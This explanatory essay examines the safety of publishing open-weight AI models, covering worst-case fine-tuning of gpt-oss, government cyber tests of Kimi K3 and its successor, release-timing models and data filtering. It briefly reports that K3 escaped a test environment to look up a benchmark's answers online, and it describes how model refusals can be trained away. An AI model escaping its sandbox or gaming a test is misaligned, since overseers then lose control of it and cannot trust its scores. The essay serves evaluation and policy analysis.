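OpenAI published no language model weights between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source. On 5 August it published gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and gpt-oss-20b, which needs 16. OpenAI said the models would complement its paid ones, reach organisations that could not afford or use a hosted service, and give developers an American base to build on. OpenAI gave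 up few sales, because two days later it released GPT-5, a much stronger closed model.

Most safety tests examine a model as its developer ships it. This understates the risk of open-weight models, since users can train the refusals away. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more testing, and Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI then tried to build the most dangerous version of the larger model they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

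The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with a web browser for looking things up. In cybersecurity, it practised capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. In both fields, the researchers rewarded successful attempts so that the model would repeat what had worked.

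The altered gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, or remove the obstacles that keep cyberattacks small. The researchers also compared the altered model with open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The altered model scored slightly higher on some biology tests, but an existing open model usually came close, and the altered model did not substantially advance what open models could do.

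The test was demanding in one respect, because few criminals have OpenAI's training software or engineers. Outside experts also reviewed the method. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself and wanted to release the model. Being weaker than o3 also left little margin of safety in biology, since OpenAI had said that year that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices with known threats. The result also reflects conditions in August 2025, and attackers will later be able to combine the same weights with better tools and training data.

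The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, which is that it uses whatever rivals have published as the baseline, however little they tested it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, and noted that Meta had released its newest Llama models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. One company can therefore publish, after minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

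### What evaluators found in Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested K3's hacking ability in the 11 days between its launch and the publication of its weights in July 2026. They released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July, four days before anyone could download the model.

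One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' programs. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The worst outcome is full control, meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The 76 per cent in the table comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

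| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 performed clearly worse than the closed models and clearly better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model. The evaluators call the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

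The gap between K3 and the closed models is also narrower for a criminal than the table suggests. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. Even at one success in ten, an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

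*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests that the security firm Irregular ran on its own copy of the model. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any challenge in the firm's suite of multi-stage attacks. K3 was the first open model to solve one. It also made progress on a harder suite that involves research into real software, but did not complete any of the tasks.

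When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it reported that K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks in its internal test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The same article reports that in August K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. A study of what malicious users could do would miss that sort of behaviour, because nobody had asked K3 to do it.

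Neither the governments' test nor Irregular's covered biology, which OpenAI had examined most closely. CAISI partly addressed this for GLM-5.2, finding that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

### Four to seven months behind

AISI also estimated how far open models in general trail closed ones. It found the closed model that an open one matches and counted the months between their release dates, a method set out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

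The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a weak cipher, and allowed five attempts at each. It judged that someone with a technical background and little security experience could do 18 of the tasks, and that eight required more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a weaker model of the same age. The estimate of four to seven months comes from these comparisons. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

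AISI trusts the results from the short tasks more than those from the network attacks, because it had few simulated networks and couldn't always tell why a model got stuck. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attack run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

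In December the institute repeated the comparison on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights by 5 November, so the open equivalent was just under five months behind. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts its cost at about $42 per successful run.

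Other measurements give similar figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's analysis, finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Open models may trail slightly more in hacking than in other skills, though the two indexes combine different tests.

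Even if open models stay the same length of time behind closed ones, the danger can rise suddenly, because closed models' abilities rise in jumps. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off had beaten the institute's hardest network in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. If the lag holds, a model that can do this will be available to download in the first half of 2027. AISI warns that past lags don't guarantee that open models will repeat the latest jumps.

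### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often answer safety objections by arguing that if they withhold a model, someone else will publish one like it, and they will only lose users and influence. OpenAI's safety framework includes a version of this argument. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly.

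The argument that someone else will release anyway depends on a substitute that is equally capable at the dangerous task. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it could point to models that people could already download and that were nearly as capable in biology. Moonshot could not do that with K3 in July, because no other open model matched it on the evaluators' tests, and the companies that owned the better closed models could refuse customers. The developer of the most capable model can only predict that a rival will soon match it.

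The substitute must also be available to the same people who would misuse the released model. For a criminal with little skill, a closed model with account checks and filters is a poor substitute, though a determined group may get past the filters, steal the weights or distil the model. Hardware also limits who can run a released model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, so a lone hacker with a laptop could not run it at home, but any company with enough chips could offer it without Moonshot's supervision.

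The argument that someone else will release anyway is weakest on timing, which developers who make it usually ignore. If a rival will publish an equal model in five months, withholding still delays public access by five months. That delay is probably more useful for defending against hacking than against biological threats, where defences take longer to develop. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for this reason.

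The argument also assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the developer's own. Suppose two companies each hold a model that would do damage if published. Each counts that damage as a loss of 4 to itself, whoever causes it, and would gain 3 in customers and attention by publishing. A company that publishes ends up at −1. A company that withholds ends up at 0 if its rival also withholds, and at −4 if the rival publishes. Both prefer that neither publishes, but publishing becomes the better choice for either company once it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to publish.

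The more companies there are, the sooner they reach that point. If a company has three rivals and thinks each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one will is 27 per cent, which is already enough. Announcing that somebody is bound to release raises everyone's estimate of that chance, which makes a release more likely.

The past two years partly fit this pattern. After R1, Alibaba and Baidu opened more, and OpenAI changed its policy within days. Meta returned to open weights after Chinese models had overtaken its own. OpenAI then used Chinese models as the baseline for gpt-oss, and Moonshot now measures its releases against American closed models. All of these companies also had commercial reasons to publish, so fear of being overtaken was not the only cause.

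Marginal risk can also mislead when every developer uses the latest release as its baseline. If each new open model is 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, no single release looks serious, but after ten releases the danger has risen by 63 per cent.

### Whom withholding delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the dispute as a planner's choice between keeping a system closed and releasing it. The planner considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal or distil the system, or find a substitute, if the developer withholds it. Opportunists use only what is easy to get. Defenders are the many people who maintain and protect software.

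If the developer withholds, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random delay. The rate λ sets how quickly this happens, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance that a group still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model therefore adds this much to a group's expected ability at that date:

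q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to each group, which Commey sets at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After one year, release adds 1.10 × 0.387 = 0.43 to the adversaries and 0.95 × 0.497 = 0.47 to the defenders. Defenders gain slightly more, even though the model is less useful to them, because more of them would otherwise have gone without it.

Release can easily help adversaries more than defenders. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and equal usefulness, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. Opportunists, who don't look for substitutes, gain the model's full usefulness whenever the developer releases it.

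Commey then considers the case most favourable to release, in which a hostile state already has an equal model and withholding can't slow it down. Publishing with default safeguards is better than staying closed if

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρ × ΔI

Δb is the yearly gain in ordinary benefits such as privacy and competition. Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year because they have the model, and Δm is the extra harm that opportunists do. ΔI is a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights, and the discount rate ρ, here 0.35, converts it into a yearly amount. With Commey's illustrative values, the condition gives the amount of harm defenders would have to prevent each year.

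| Yearly amount | Safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse | Safeguards deter nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in ordinary benefits, Δb | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Added casual misuse, Δm | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Cost of irreversibility, ρ × ΔI | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Defensive gain needed, Δh | more than 0.08 | more than 0.47 |

Even when the substitute argument holds completely for the most dangerous adversary, release still has to pass a test, and that test is more than five times as hard to pass if the safeguards deter nobody. For hacking, K3 and K3.1 Pro are close to the case in the right-hand column, since neither refused the evaluators' tasks.

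The full model compares four policies. With its illustrative values, the best policy is to give selected defenders the system first and publish it with safeguards about 1.7 years later. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, followed by permanent closure and then release with minimal restrictions. Commey warns against reading the 1.7 years as advice because it is close to the calculation's two-year limit. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent and permanent closure in 18.3 per cent, but these shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions.

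The answer depends on quantities nobody has measured, such as how long real adversaries take to find a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection. So the model is more useful for showing which facts developers would need before claiming that a rival makes their caution pointless.

It also shows where business motives bias the choice. A company that sells access profits from staying closed whether or not that protects anyone. If a company instead releases weights to undercut a rival or set a standard, it gets those gains, while most of the harm from misuse falls on strangers. Commey's planner would count both the gains and the harm, but a company's board has no obligation to.

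### What openness does for safety

The best evidence that defenders need open weights is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, an open model, to analyse its break-in and help repair the harm. The case is stronger because keeping a model closed did not prevent the break-in. Commey recounts how OpenAI traced the intrusion to an internal research model that it had been running with reduced safeguards during hacking tests, and nobody outside the company had the weights.

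One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and it isn't clear that publishing the research model, which OpenAI called IM1, would have prevented the attack. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and holding a tested open model in reserve. Commey suggests that a supplier could instead offer identified emergency teams a less restricted mode. That would suit a power company better than a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

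The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a disagreement between Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, and Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI companies' safety. Delangue says that systems that stop one attack can hold off millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Both could be right about different victims. A fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it, so the benefit depends on how many people install it and how soon.

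Outside research also depends on having the weights. Irregular could test K3 on its own terms because it ran its own copy, whereas the two governments had to work around Moonshot's hosting when they tested the model before the weights came out. AISI says some of its research on how models work also requires weights. Researchers can also recheck a finding on the same file years later.

Open weights also spread power, though weights alone spread it only to those who can run them. The cut-off of Anthropic's models in June showed how much one company, or its government, can decide for everyone else. Commey accounts for this by assigning closed systems, too, a possible one-time loss, from political capture or a failure that affects every customer at once. The share of cases in which closure is best falls from 25.8 per cent when that loss is in the lowest quarter of its range to 12.7 per cent when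 it is in the highest.

### Staged release, thresholds and missing data

Between publishing a model at once and never publishing it, a developer can release it in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI published a small version first and larger ones over the following months while it looked for misuse, and published the largest 264 days after announcing the model. It found no strong evidence of misuse in that time. But about six months after the announcement, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two Brown University graduates published their own copy of it.

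Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that a selected defender has protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The table applies the formula with the illustrative rates above, which assume defenders need about five months on average to turn access into protection.

| Head start | Chance that protection is ready in time |
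|---|---|
| 11 days, as with K3 | 7% |
| 6 months | 60% |
| 264 days, as with GPT-2 | 66% |
| No limit | 72% |

K3's 11 days gave the two governments time for a partial test but did little for defenders. Even an unlimited head start fails more than a quarter of the time here, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Commey would hold the public release until defenders have achieved certain results, such as tested repairs for the programs most at risk. A commercial developer would find that hard to accept, since it could not tell customers when the weights would arrive.

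Because closed models are ahead of open ones, defenders who can buy access to closed models already get a rough head start. It lasts only until rivals catch up, and defenders without a budget or an American account don't get it.

Thresholds determine in advance which models a developer may publish. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which a developer earns the right to release more capable models by demonstrating that they are safe. Choosing what to measure is difficult. Beijing's draft sets a threshold for the number of calculations used in training, among other tests. K3 would probably fall below that threshold even with the 104 billion active weights that Irregular reports, about twice the earlier estimate. A rule based on calculations alone would therefore probably have missed K3, which can complete a simulated attack on a company.

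Thresholds based on ability catch such a model, and they can be fixed or moving. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is fixed because it compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so rivals' later releases don't raise it. Moonshot uses a moving threshold. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports Moonshot's principle that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and its claim that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

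AISI's December test is roughly consistent with that claim, since K3.1 Pro matched a model more than four months older. But after the June suspension, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations, while Moonshot gave a similar ability to anyone with enough chips, without the safeguards. Under a moving threshold, closed companies set the limit for open ones, so any closed company that takes a risk raises it for everybody.

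Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model, a safeguard that would remain even if someone removed the model's refusals. Moonshot did this before publishing K3.1 Pro. It had noticed that the model kept getting better at attacking software during training, although nobody had aimed for that. It traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later stages, and removed both while keeping ordinary coding tasks.

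Moonshot then tested versions with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The version without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0 per cent. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still scored far above K3's 33.3 per cent and close to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's 85.7 per cent. A model that writes and repairs programs well has learned most of what it needs to break them. The removal did Moonshot little commercial harm, and it came a week after Beijing's draft proposed licences for AI tools that find software flaws. Maier nevertheless values Moonshot's decision to publish both figures, which other developers could be asked to do as well.

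Biology may suit this method better, because the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and easier to separate from the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models with 6.9 billion weights. The models kept their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing material. They could still use such information when it came from the question or a search tool. OpenAI also filtered some chemical and biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, and its worst-case test allowed for this weakness by giving the altered model a web browser. Filtering protects best against misuse that depends on knowledge a search engine can't find.
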